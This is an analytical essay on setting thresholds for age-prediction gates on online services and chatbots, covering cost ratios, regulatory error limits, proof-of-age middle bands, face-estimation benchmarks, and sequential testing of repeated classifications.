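According to Biometric Update, New York's rules for social media feeds allow a method to miss at most 0.1% of children up to 7, 1% of those aged 8 to 13, 2% of those aged 14 and 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. The NYC Health Department (2025) had praised this tiered design as better than a single limit.

By the earlier breakdown, the invented classifier would fail to meet the limit at every age from 13 to 17. If the scores at each age follow the same bell curve, the company could meet the limits for every age except 15 by restricting about 183,000 adults. Meeting the 2% limit for 15-year-olds as well would raise that to about 256,000. The limit is also 2% at 14, but 15-year-olds are harder for the classifier to detect, so their limit determines the cut-off applied to all adults.

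New York proposed no limit on the share of adults turned away, arguing that companies already want to let through as many adults as possible. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments*, replied that companies weigh this against the expense of running several age checks and helping users whose first check fails. They cited an Australian trial in which a face-estimation program rejected 53% of 18-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over.

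Rescorla and Cooper have the stronger argument. An adult in restricted mode may keep using the service, so the company loses less than the adult does, while missing a minor can lead to a lawsuit. Rescorla and Cooper proposed keeping the ceilings on missed minors and adding a limit on the share of adults who can't prove their age by any method the company offers. The limit has to cover all the methods together because a single classifier may be unable to meet both caps. For example, no cut-off on the invented classifier would miss 5% of minors or fewer while restricting only 10% of adults. They also asked the state to drop a separate "total accuracy minimum", which counts inconclusive results along with missed minors, arguing that it measures how often a method gives an answer and ignores how many adults get the wrong one. The final rules kept that minimum, according to Inside Privacy.

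### Lowest cost or guaranteed protection

The argument over New York's rules reflects a disagreement about how much protection a gate should give each minor. A company that minimizes the total harm from errors protects minors less when adults greatly outnumber them. At a ratio of 9, it would set the invented classifier to miss 11% of minors if they are 10% of users, but 40% if they are 1%. A 15-year-old on the second service is no less vulnerable than one on the first, and a parent could fairly object that their child's safety shouldn't depend on how many adults have signed up.

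A ceiling keeps that child's protection constant. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which one group becomes half as common as the other. The cut-off with the fewest total errors moves, and the smaller group's error rate rises to 25.7%, while a cut-off chosen to hold that rate at 5% does not move. An auditor can also test a ceiling without having to agree with the company's value judgments.

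The objection is that the guarantee still burdens somebody. For the invented classifier, a 5% ceiling implies a cost ratio of 25 when minors are 10% of users, 136 when they are 2%, and 275 when they are 1%. People who choose a ceiling to avoid putting a number on harm are still choosing a cost ratio, and they don't know what it is unless they calculate it.

A company can apply both principles by calculating the cut-off that minimizes expected cost and the highest cut-off that meets the ceiling, then using whichever is lower. With a cost ratio of 8 and a 5% ceiling, it would use the cut-off that meets the ceiling. Compared with the cost-minimizing cut-off, this would catch 6,900 more minors and restrict 96,700 more adults, or 14 more adults for each additional minor caught. If the managers think that is too many, they can argue for a looser ceiling, pay for a better classifier or make it easier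 for adults to prove their age. If they think catching one more minor is well worth restricting 14 more adults, their stated ratio of 8 was probably too low.

### Choosing when people dispute the ratio

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006 for doctors who disagree about how much worse it is to miss a disease than to treat someone unnecessarily. A decision curve plots the net benefit of a test across a range of cut-offs. In the terms used here,

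net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) / cost ratio

For the invented classifier at a ratio of 8, the net benefit is 0.088 − 0.090 / 8, or about 0.077. The gate is as good as one that catches 77 minors in every 1,000 accounts without restricting any adults. Restricting nobody has a net benefit of zero, and restricting everybody has one of 0.1 − 0.9 / 8, or about −0.013, so at this ratio having no gate is better than restricting everyone.

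Repeating the calculation at other ratios shows when disagreement about the ratio changes the decision. If the company receives only a flag, without the score behind it, acting on the flag is better than restricting nobody when the ratio is above about 1, and better than restricting everybody when it is below 67.5. People who put the ratio at 5 and people who put it at 50 can therefore agree to use the flag. Someone who puts it at 100 should want everyone restricted unless the company can supply the score itself, in which case the best cut-off still leaves 60% of adults unrestricted.

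Vickers and colleagues also subtract the harm done by the test itself. For age prediction, that includes the loss of privacy from software examining everyone's behavior, which the cost ratio leaves out. Let one point be the harm of restricting one adult. At a ratio of 8, the invented service would incur 100,000 × 8, or 800,000 points, without a gate and 12,000 × 8 + 90,000, or 186,000 points, with one. The gate therefore saves 614,000 points across a million accounts. It is worth having unless being examined harms the average user by more than 0.61 points, which is over half the burden of a proof-of-age check. Some civil-liberties groups might well rate the harm that high.

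Even if everyone agrees to use the classifier, the cut-off is still undecided, because the ratio worked out earlier ranged from 4 to 44 depending on the assumptions about self-harm. The next table shows how many points worse the result is when the cut-off is chosen for one ratio and another turns out to be right.

| Cut-off chosen for a ratio of | If the right ratio is 4 | If it is 8 | If it is 44 |
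|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 15,000 | 479,000 |
| 8 | 11,000 | 0 | 228,000 |
| 20 | 61,000 | 27,000 | 43,000 |
| 44 | 137,000 | 90,000 | 0 |

A cut-off for a ratio of about 20 is never the best of the four, but it never does very badly either. Weighting the three candidate ratios equally gives nearly the same cut-off, because their average is 18.7.

This result depends on what people disagree about. The table fixes the loss to an adult at one point and varies the harm to a minor, which suits a dispute over self-harm advice. If everyone agreed about the harm to minors but disagreed about how much adults lose, the company should average the adults' losses, which are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/44 of the harm from a missed minor. The average is about 0.13, which corresponds to a ratio of only 7.5. Flores and colleagues make a similar point about prostate cancer, where patients may agree on the value of survival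 but differ over how bad the side effects of treatment are. A company should find out which side of the ratio is in dispute before averaging.

A disputed range is also a reason to test classifiers only at the cut-offs somebody might use. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer. Experts disagree about how high a patient's risk should be before they recommend preventive drugs, with cut-offs ranging from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to work well around 2% did worst when the researchers averaged performance over all possible cut-offs, but best when they averaged it over the disputed range. For the invented service, the relevant range runs from about 2% (a ratio of 44) to 20% (a ratio of 4), so a classifier's performance at a cut-off of 50% is irrelevant.

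### One score, several cut-offs

So far, a flag has switched everything on or off together. In ChatGPT, for example, a single judgment that a user is under 18 turns on all of the teen version's limits, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). This is easy to explain to users, but it applies one cost ratio to behaviors that should have very different ones.

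A company can use the same score with a separate cut-off for each behavior. Suppose the invented service gates three behaviors, with the penalties below, measured in points.

| Behavior | Loss to a restricted adult | Cost of a missed minor | Cost ratio | Cut-off | Missed minors | Wrongly restricted adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 1,400 | 361,700 |
| Violent role-play | 0.4 | 3.6 | 9 | 10% | 11,000 | 98,700 |
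| Frank sexual-health advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 36,900 | 15,200 |
| All three as a package | 1.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 6.6% | 7,900 | 133,000 |

The total penalty is about 245,000 points under the package and about 155,000 under the three separate cut-offs, a reduction of more than a third with the same classifier. The package is too strict about health advice and too lax about erotica. An account with a 7% chance of belonging to a minor would lose all three behaviors under the package, but only erotica under separate cut-offs.

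Elkan's advice on training supports keeping a single score. Some teams try to build a cost ratio into a classifier by changing the mix of training examples. Elkan argues that this has little effect on several standard kinds of classifier, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterward. A company that follows this advice can change its cut-off for violent role-play without retraining the classifier.

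Restricted mode benefits teenagers only if its restrictions work. Fowler reported that some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers worked in tests while others failed, including those meant to stop it from doing their homework. Where restricted mode changes nothing, the cost ratio is zero and the cut-off is 100%, so the company shouldn't restrict any adult on account of a failed protection until it has fixed that protection.

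For behaviors with a very high ratio, the company might do without the classifier. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, urged New York to let platforms turn off addictive feeds and nighttime notifications for everybody and check the age only of users who ask to turn them on. If the invented service did this for erotica and no adult asked for it, the loss would be 900,000 × 0.1, or 90,000 points, compared with about 50,000 using the classifier. But many adults wouldn't miss the feature, and those who wanted it could prove their age. The actual loss could easily be lower than 50,000, and the company wouldn't have to guess anyone's age to decide who gets erotica.

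Separate cut-offs have drawbacks. Users may struggle to understand why the model will write a violent scene but not a sexual one, and support staff will have to explain it. The arithmetic also relies on an adult's losses adding up across behaviors, whereas a single proof-of-age check would restore all the behaviors at once. And minors make up a different share of the people who ask for each behavior, so the company has to adjust the shared score to each base rate before applying the cut-off.

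## Adding a middle band and a proof-of-age check

A company with a single cut-off at 10% places the same restrictions on an account with an 11% chance of belonging to a minor as on one with a 99% chance. It is far less sure about the first account and could ask for proof of age. With two cut-offs, the company can give the ordinary model to users who are very probably adults, restrict users who are very probably minors, and ask everyone in between for proof.

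### Where the band starts and stops

Let the loss to an adult who stays in restricted mode be 1. Suppose a missed minor costs 9 and a proof-of-age check costs 0.2, which covers the user's trouble and loss of privacy. If the check is always right and everybody takes it, the expected costs for an account with probability p of belonging to a minor are:

allow: 9 × p

restrict: 1 − p

ask for proof: 0.2

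Asking costs less than allowing when 9p is more than 0.2, so when p is above 2.2%. It costs less than restricting when 1 − p is more than 0.2, so when p is below 80%. In general,

lower cut-off = cost of a check / cost of a missed minor

upper cut-off = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a restricted adult)

The estimated harm to a missed minor therefore affects only the lower cut-off. If the harm were 45 instead of 9, the band would start at 0.4% but still end at 80%. The burden of the check affects both cut-offs. As it rises, they move closer until they meet at 10%, the old single cut-off, when the burden is 0.9. Above that level, asking for proof of age is never worthwhile.

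The next table applies both rules to the invented service, using the same bell curves as before.

| | One cut-off (10%) | Two cut-offs (2.2% and 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed minors | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly restricted adults | 98,700 | 3,200 |
| Adults asked for proof | 0 | 248,800 |
| Minors asked for proof | 0 | 56,100 |
| Total cost | about 197,000 | about 92,000 |

The second cut-off more than halves the total cost. But the service now asks three in ten users, most of them adults, for proof of age, and those checks account for two-thirds of the remaining cost.

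### When people refuse the check or beat it

Some adults will refuse to take the check, have no document to show, or fail a selfie test. Some minors will pass, perhaps by using an older brother's face. Let r be the share of adults who stay restricted after the company asks for proof, and m the share of minors who pass as adults. The band becomes:

lower cut-off = (0.2 + r) / (9 × (1 − m) + r)

upper cut-off = (1 − r − 0.2) / (1 − r + 9 × m)

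| Adults who stay restricted (r) | Minors who pass (m) | Ask for proof between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.2% and 80% |
| 20% | 0% | 4.3% and 75% |
| 0% | 10% | 2.5% and 42% |
| 20% | 10% | 4.8% and 35% |
| 40% | 30% | 9.0% and 12% |
| 40% | 40% | no band |

When some minors pass the check, the main effect is to lower the upper cut-off, because every likely minor the company asks for proof gets a chance to escape the restrictions. Adults who don't get through the check mainly raise the lower cut-off. With 20% of adults left restricted and 10% of minors passing, the best band on the invented service has a total cost of about 161,000. That is still better than a single cut-off, but these errors remove about two-thirds of the saving.

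A company that restricts accounts above the upper cut-off can still let adults lift the restriction by proving their age. It could accept a selfie from accounts scored between 5% and 35% and require a document from those scored higher, since fewer minors should be able to get past a document check.

The company also has to decide which mode users get before they answer. Until then it can only allow or restrict, so the old cut-off of 10% still applies. A user with a 5% chance of being a minor keeps the ordinary model, while a user at 30% gets the restricted one. The user at 5% needs a deadline, because a minor who already has the ordinary model gains nothing by replying. Missing the deadline is also evidence that the user is a minor. If 80% of adults and 10% of minors pass the check, not passing multiplies the odds that a user is a minor by 4.5, which raises a 5% probability to 19%.

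### Demanding proof or inviting an appeal

OpenAI restricts flagged ChatGPT users first and invites them to appeal, rather than using a middle band of this kind. At its original setting, the invented service wrongly flags 90,000 adults. If 60% of them successfully appeal, 54,000 get the ordinary model back and 36,000 remain restricted. That raises the gate's overall specificity from 90% to 96%, and the share of restricted accounts that belong to minors from 49% to 71%.

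Those figures hold only if no minor wins an appeal. If 5% of the 88,000 flagged minors did, the number of missed minors would rise from 12,000 to 16,400. At 9 points each, the extra 4,400 would reduce the total by 39,600 points. The 54,000 adults who won appeals gained 0.8 points each after subtracting the points lost to the check, or 43,200 in total. The minors' successful appeals would therefore cancel almost all the benefit, and this could happen if one in ten flagged minors appealed and half of those succeeded. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many ChatGPT users appeal, how many succeed, or how many of those are minors.

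Allowing appeals also lowers the best first cut-off. If 60% of flagged adults lose 0.2 by taking a check and 40% lose the full 1, the average loss is 0.52. If no minors win appeals, the best single cut-off drops from 10% to 0.52 / 9.52, or about 5.5%. A company should make this adjustment only if its cost ratio ignores appeals. The earlier ratio of 8 already included adults who took the check, so lowering the cut-off again would count them twice.

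The alternative is to demand proof from all 178,000 flagged users. The checks would add 35,600 points. If 90% of the adults complied and passed, the 9,000 still restricted would lose 1 point each, bringing the total to 44,600. If users are instead invited to appeal, 54,000 adults take the check, which adds 10,800 points. Suppose that of the 36,000 who stay restricted, 27,000 never want anything the restricted mode withholds. The other 9,000 lose 1 point each, and the total is 19,800. Inviting appeals gives a lower total here because people who don't care about the restrictions don't have to do anything.

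But adults can lose something from a restriction they don't notice. An adult who asks about a medication and gets a vaguer answer may never learn that a better one was available. If all 36,000 lost the full point, the total loss from inviting appeals would be 46,800 points, slightly more than from demanding proof. The choice therefore depends on how visible the restrictions are. A refusal to write a sex scene is obvious, so the adults who mind will appeal. For changes that users can't see, the company should prompt them or leave the behavior unrestricted.

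Requiring proof of age also gives every flagged minor a chance to pass the check. If 10% would pass, up to 8,800 would be wrongly cleared as adults. If the check were optional and only three in ten minors appealed, 2,640 would be cleared, though those who appeal are probably better at cheating.

### Challenge 25 and the selfie check

Under Challenge 25, a challenge-age rule familiar from alcohol sales, anyone who looks under 25 must show proof of age. Everyone who looks under 25 falls in the middle band, because sellers refuse nobody on looks alone. The threshold is seven years above the legal limit of 18 because it is hard to judge exact age from a face.

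NIST's main figure for this rule is the share of 17-year-olds whom a face-estimation program judges to be 25 or older. The lowest share was 4.7% in May 2024 (Biometric Update, *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*) and 2.4% that October (Biometric Update, *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*). In the results of May 15, 2026, it was 1.7%, for a program from the German company Dermalog (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). The last two figures each have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the improvement since October 2024 could be due to chance.

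The choice of program matters more than the recent trend. The August 2025 update of NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 programs, which passed between 1.9% and 52% of 17-year-olds. A program from Viante.AI asked the lowest share of adults for more proof, 3.6%, but passed 37% of 17-year-olds. Singal (2026) points out in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings also change with the weight given to each age, the image resolution and the threshold. A company should therefore look up the error rate for its own users and challenge age.

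The strictest program in that update, from the French company Idemia, shows what a low error rate costs young adults.

| True age | Judged to be 25 or older |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.8% |
| 17 | 1.9% |
| 18 | 3.0% |
| 19 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 10.2% |

A seller using it would ask 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds for a document. Across all adults from 18 to 71, with every year of age counted equally, the seller would ask only 14%, because most of them are well over 25. Raising the challenge age to 28 would cut the share of 17-year-olds who pass to 0.7%, but the seller would then ask 19% of adults for a document.

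NIST suggested at a 2024 conference that, with good thresholds, estimating age from a face might work as well as reading the birth date on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon*. The later figures make this plausible for keeping minors out, but they show that face estimation works less well than a document for letting 18-year-olds in.

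These tests may also overstate how accurate the programs are in ordinary use. Hanaoka and colleagues used archived official photographs and did not test disguises, makeup or attempts to fool the camera. Accuracy was worse on webcam pictures taken at border crossings than on photographs taken in immigration offices, and it varied with sex and region of birth. A selfie taken in dim light by a teenager who wants to look older is a harder case than any of these.

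### Errors that both tests share

The likelihood ratios of a classifier and a selfie check can be multiplied only if their errors are independent among minors and among adults. Suppose the selfie check passes 10% of minors and, in a trial on adults of all ages, fails 5.8%. Failing it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.058, or about 15.5. On the invented service, the odds that a flagged user is a minor are 0.98. Multiplying gives odds of about 15 to 1 for a flagged user who also fails the selfie check, or a 94% chance of being a minor.

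That calculation is valid only if the two tests' errors are unrelated within each group, but here both depend on age. The classifier wrongly flags 18,000 adults aged 18, 36,000 aged 19 to 24 and 36,000 who are older, according to the earlier breakdown. Suppose the selfie check fails 50% of 18-year-olds, 20% of those aged 19 to 24 and 1% of older adults. These rates average to the same 5.8% across all 900,000 adults. But the check fails 16,560 (18%) of the 90,000 flagged adults, while the company expected about 5,200. A flagged user who fails the selfie check therefore has an 83% chance of being a minor, not 94%.

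The check therefore works worst for the adults who most need it. A 19-year-old student who writes about exams is likely to look 19 too. The remedy is to test the second check on people the first one flagged, rather than on a general sample, and to offer evidence that doesn't depend on appearance.

The share of minors who pass the check depends on which ones the company asks. Flagged minors as a whole tend to be younger than average, and a face check catches younger teenagers more easily. With a middle band, the company has already restricted the most obvious minors, so those it asks for proof are more likely to be 16 or 17. A pass rate measured on all teenagers will probably underestimate how many of them pass.

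A second selfie helps with errors that vary from photo to photo, but not with errors that repeat. Hanaoka and colleagues ran several age-estimation programs on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who photographs himself every day. The estimates varied from one day to the next and were almost always too high, typically by about five years. Averaging more photographs would smooth out the daily variation but would not correct the overestimate. Adding a second company's program might not help either, because the different programs all overestimated his age. A 16-year-old whose age is overestimated in the same way could pass repeated selfie checks.

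### Filters that hand doubtful cases to documents

Cameras on a virtual-reality headset can capture the wearer's hands but not their face. For *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance and Child Safety*, Bovo, Loukas and Davis (2026) photographed the backs of the hands of 436 people aged 10 to 67 and trained standard image models to estimate age from the photos. They tested the preferred model at three settings on people whose photos were not used in training.

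| Setting | 16- and 17-year-olds admitted | Adults turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 22% | 26% |
| Recommended | 6% | 52% |
| Strictest | 0% | 63% |

The strictest setting admitted no minors, but it also turned away 95% of adults aged 18 and 19 and 77% of those in their thirties. Used as the final decision on the invented service, it would restrict 567,000 adults if they resembled the adults in the study, which is far too many. Bovo and colleagues propose it as a first filter, which clears 37% of adults without a document and sends everyone else to a stricter check. At 0.2 points each, 567,000 checks come to about 113,000 points, so the filter is worth considering only where the alternative is to check everybody.

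Averaging several pictures helped more than tightening the setting. At the recommended setting, the share of 16- and 17-year-olds admitted fell from 6% with one picture to 2.2% with two and zero with four, while the share of adults admitted stayed at 48%. Much of the error therefore seems to have come from features of the individual picture, such as the light or the angle of the hand, rather than from the person.

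The zeros are weak evidence, however, because the test group contained only 37 adults and 29 minors, seven of them aged 16 or 17. Having sixteen pictures of each person doesn't make up for the small number of people. Even with no errors among the minors, their true error rate could be about 10%, and the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds could be about 35%.

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* describes a middle band based on far more data. The system, built for India's Aadhaar identity program, estimates an applicant's age from a photograph and compares it with the age they declare. If the two ages fall on opposite sides of a legal limit, and the estimate is far enough from the limit, an operator reviews the case. The program treats estimates close to the limit as inconclusive and relies on documents.

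| Band around age 18 | Minors judged to be adults | Adults judged to be minors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 2.35% |
| 1.8 years either side | 2.15% | 0.78% |
| 2.9 years either side | 1.00% | 0.38% |

Both errors fall at once, which moving a single cut-off can't achieve. But the researchers counted only confident errors, so part of the improvement comes from not judging the hard cases. The study did not test the documents, which determine whether applicants in the band end up correctly classified. The researchers also chose the 2.9-year band to bring the first error down to 1% on the same images they report results for, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. The "true" ages are the declared ones, so if a 16-year-old had registered as 19, a correct estimate would count as an error.

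A chatbot company can copy Aadhaar's middle band but not the safeguard behind it, because Aadhaar has an operator in the room and an applicant who came to prove who they are. A chatbot user may not have a document to hand or want to show one.

### The Australian trial

The Australian government funded a large trial of age checks before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, ran the trial and published the results in August 2025. The part on estimating age from faces included more than 27,000 image tests, mostly on school pupils.

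The trial's main advice was to use a middle band. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) describes a grey zone of about two to three years on either side of an age limit, where estimates are too uncertain to act on. In its example for a limit of 18, a service accepts anyone estimated to be 21 or over, refuses anyone estimated to be under 15, and asks everyone else for further evidence. These cut-offs are based only on the size of the errors, so a company would still have to adjust them for the harm each kind of error does and the price of a check.

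The report's own results don't support its claim that errors are negligible outside the grey zone, or its example that a gate set at 13 reliably rejects children of 11 and 12. When the trial tested seven companies' systems at a limit of 13, apparently without any margin, they passed 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds. They did little better at a limit of 16.

| True age | Passed a gate set at 16 |
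|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |

Even these figures leave out two companies whose systems did consistently badly. The text accompanying the table also gives lower rejection rates for 16- and 17-year-olds (8.5% and 2.6%) than the table does (13.9% and 8.7%), with no explanation for the difference.

The Age Check Certification Scheme argues that nobody should expect an age estimate to apply an exact limit. In its view, people misunderstand the technology if they object that a system can't enforce a limit of 16 when it passes nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds. The Scheme says a service must either accept a margin of error or set a higher threshold. A higher threshold will reject some eligible people, so the service must give them another way to prove their age.

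That answer is correct but incomplete. It is the argument for a middle band, but it moves the difficulty to people near the limit. Rescorla and Cooper pointed out to New York that one program in the trial rejected about half of 18-year-olds. The report is also wrong about what a margin does. When the limit was 13, systems accepted at least 95% of eligible users only from age 16 upward, so the report recommends requiring an estimated age of 16. That would keep out more children under 13, but it would also reject more of the eligible 13- to 15-year-olds whose rejection was the problem.

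So the trial's defense depends on the second check. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F Successive Validation* (2025) describes checks used in sequence. A service might first infer age from account data, then ask for a selfie if the result is unclear, and finally ask for a document. Eight companies described systems of this kind, and many would not rely on a face estimate that fell within two years of an age limit. The report compares the process to the way a shopkeeper looks at a customer and asks for identification only when in doubt.

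It also identifies the main risk, that services will use the last step routinely and collect more data than they need, particularly from people near the age limit. These people often have the least proof of their age. Young adults, recent migrants and some First Nations Australians may have no formal identification, and those without it will remain restricted if the last step requires a document.

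The report calls sequential checks "operationally effective", but nobody in the trial ran a complete sequence on real users. The evaluators interviewed companies, read their descriptions and reviewed example user journeys. They explain that a sequence is a combination of methods, not a technology, and that other parts of the trial tested the components separately. This is a poor reason for not testing the combination, because errors that two checks share don't show up when each is tested alone. Under the international standard that the trial followed, the methods should work independently of each other, but two systems can run on separate software and still make mistakes about the same people.

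The accuracy of a component can also vary a good deal between groups of people. Persona, which runs ChatGPT's age checks, took part in the trial, and its average error ranged from 0.86 years in some groups to 3.31 in others. With an error of 0.86 years, a selfie could settle many cases near 18, but with an error of 3.31 years, most of those users would need a document. To find out which applies, a company would have to send people of known age through its own classifier, selfie check and document check in turn, and count how many end up in the wrong mode.

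## Testing the same account again and again

The error rates so far describe a single run of a classifier, but a live service keeps collecting evidence and rerunning the classifier. An adult whom OpenAI's classifier judged correctly in March can be misjudged as a minor in April and lose access to the ordinary model. A company can't work out from its error rate per run alone how many adults it will restrict in a year.

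### How errors accumulate

Suppose the invented service reruns its classifier every month, each run flags 2% of adults, and a flag stays until the adult proves their age. If errors are independent from month to month, an adult has a 0.98¹², or 78.5%, chance of going a year without being flagged. The classifier would flag the other 21.5%, about 194,000 adults, at least once, even though its measured specificity would still be 98% every month.

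Repetition also catches more minors. If each run flagged only 30% of them, 12 independent runs over a year would flag 98.6%. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) proves that when a system flags anything that crosses a fixed cut-off even once, an extra look never reduces the number of catches or false alarms. The paper is about detecting AI-generated video, but the proof applies to any series of scores because the highest score so far never falls.

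The 21.5% figure assumes that errors on repeated tests are independent. In one part of the speech study of 5- to 11-year-olds, Stewart and colleagues asked Google's model 27 times whether each of 28 children was over 13, and 6.1% of its answers were wrong. If the errors were independent, the model should have misjudged about 23 of the children (1 − 0.939²⁷, or 82%) at least once. It misjudged 19 (68%), though with so few children, chance could explain much of that gap. The evidence against independence is clearer for Nvidia's model, which was wrong 17.4% of the time. Independent errors at that rate would have led it to misjudge nearly every child at least once, but it got five of the 28 right every time.

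The gap appears because errors cluster in the same people. A classifier may misjudge a child with a deep voice several times, but that child counts only once as a misjudged child. Errors would also cluster among adults on the invented service. All three rows below have a false-flag rate of 2% a month.

| How the monthly false flags are spread | Adults flagged at least once in a year |
|---|---|
| Every adult has the same 2% risk each month | 194,000 (21.5%) |
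| One adult in ten has an 11% risk, the rest 1% | 160,000 (17.8%) |
| The same adults draw a flag every month | 18,000 (2%) |

Clustering reduces the number of adults affected, but it makes the high-risk ones more likely to be flagged. In the middle row, the classifier flags three-quarters of the high-risk tenth within a year. A company can't tell from monthly totals which row applies to it, so it has to follow the same adults from month to month.

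Medical researchers faced a related problem when they began testing results before a trial had finished. Suppose two treatments are equally good and each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that at least one test finds a difference when researchers repeat the test as data accumulate. The middle column shows what that chance would be if the tests were independent.

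| Number of tests | Independent tests | Tests on accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Successive tests share most of their data, so errors accumulate more slowly than they would if the tests were independent. But they keep accumulating, and with unlimited testing the chance of a false finding reaches 100%. Much the same problem arises when a classifier rereads an account's whole history every month.

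### One cut-off for the whole year

Cakiroglu and colleagues also prove that a single cut-off can control false alarms if the company sets it using the highest score each person reaches over the whole period. The invented service would run its classifier for 12 months on adults whose ages it knows, note each adult's highest score, and choose a cut-off that only 10% of them reach. This method keeps the yearly false-flag rate at about 10% whether or not the errors cluster, because it counts people instead of runs. If the errors were independent, a 10% yearly rate would mean that each monthly run could flag only about 0.9% of adults.

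Recalculating the cut-off every month, so that 10% of adults have crossed it by that month, doesn't give the same protection. February's cut-off is lower than December's because adults have had less time to produce a high score. Some adults cross February's cut-off who would never have reached December's, so more than 10% of adults cross a cut-off during the year.

The guarantee also requires that users keep behaving like the adults in the sample. In the video tests, the false-alarm rate stayed on target when the real videos resembled the calibration videos and rose above it when they didn't. A gate's false-alarm rate could rise in the same way if a new study tool drew thousands of university students to a chatbot.

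### Wald's sequential test

A company that reruns a classifier on a schedule may wait longer than it needs to in clear cases and decide too early in doubtful ones. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Factories used it for quality control. It treats each new cue as a likelihood ratio and adds up the logarithms, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios:

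evidence from a cue = ln(probability from a minor / probability from an adult)

The total starts at zero. A cue that is more likely from a minor raises it, and one that is more likely from an adult lowers it. The company chooses the error rates it will accept and computes two bounds:

flag the account if the total reaches ln((1 − miss rate) / false-flag rate)

treat the user as an adult if the total falls to ln(miss rate / (1 − false-flag rate))

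Between the bounds, the company keeps collecting evidence. With a false-flag rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the upper bound is ln(0.95 / 0.01), or 4.55, and the lower bound is ln(0.05 / 0.99), or −2.99. A cue that minors are three times as likely as adults to show adds ln 3, or 1.10. Four such cues bring the total to 4.39, slightly below the upper bound, and a fifth brings it to 5.49. Five independent cues are enough to flag an account, even though each is weak evidence alone. Clearing an account takes only three equally strong cues that the user is an adult.

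The bounds don't depend on the base rate, but the chance that a flagged user is a minor does. At the upper bound, the evidence is 95 times as likely if the user is a minor as if the user is an adult. On the invented service, which has nine adults for every minor, a user flagged at that bound has a 91% chance of being a minor. If minors held only 2% of the accounts, the chance would be 66%.

Suppose three-quarters of a minor's cues point to a minor and three-quarters of an adult's point to an adult, so that every cue has a ratio of 3 one way or the other. The test then needs an average of about nine cues to reach a decision for a minor and six for an adult. It misses 3.7% of minors and flags 0.4% of adults. A test that collected the same number of cues from everybody would need 19 to keep both error rates this low. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low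 as these can use fewer observations on average, as Fischer and Ramdas explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024).

Both error rates came out lower than the company asked for because the total moves in steps of 1.10 and overshoots the bounds. But Fischer and Ramdas point out that Wald's formulas assume the total lands exactly on a bound, and that in general they guarantee only that the two error rates won't add up to more than the sum requested. Either rate alone can be slightly too high. Using ln(1 / false-flag rate) and ln(miss rate) as the bounds instead keeps each rate within its requested limit. Here those bounds are 4.61 and −3.00, so the safer version adds almost nothing to the length of the test.

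A larger difference can arise between the error rates a company enters into the formulas and the ones it gets. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), which adapts Wald's test to online product experiments, reports one simulation in which an input of 7.7% produced a false-alarm rate of 5%. It advises anyone who uses the test to tune the inputs on their own kind of data and publish the rates they measure.

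### When cues repeat each other

Adding the logarithms is correct only if the cues are independent among minors and among adults. Suppose 60% of minors and 20% of adults ask about school homework in a given week. That cue has a ratio of 3, so five such weeks would take an account over the upper bound. If the weeks were independent, only about 290 of the 900,000 adults would ask five weeks in a row, and an account with that record would have a 96% chance of belonging to a minor.

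But the adults who ask are probably the same parents and teachers every week. If exactly the same people ask each time, minors included, later weeks add no evidence. After five weeks, the ratio is still 3 and the chance that the user is a minor is 25%. The test would flag 180,000 adults as almost certain to be minors.

The simplest remedy is to count such a cue once. A company can also measure how often known minors and known adults show each combination of cues, and use the ratio for the combination. Some sequential statistical methods tolerate dependent observations, but some of these approach their stated error rate only as the wait before the first check of the data gets longer, according to *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022). For a gate, a longer wait leaves users in the wrong mode for longer.

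Many teams instead require several suspicious results in a row, which greatly reduces false flags if errors are independent. With a 2% monthly false-flag rate, requiring two suspicious results in a row would cut the share of adults the invented service wrongly flags in a year from 21.5% to 0.4%. But if each monthly run caught 60% of minors, the average time to flag a minor would rise from 1.7 months to 4.4.

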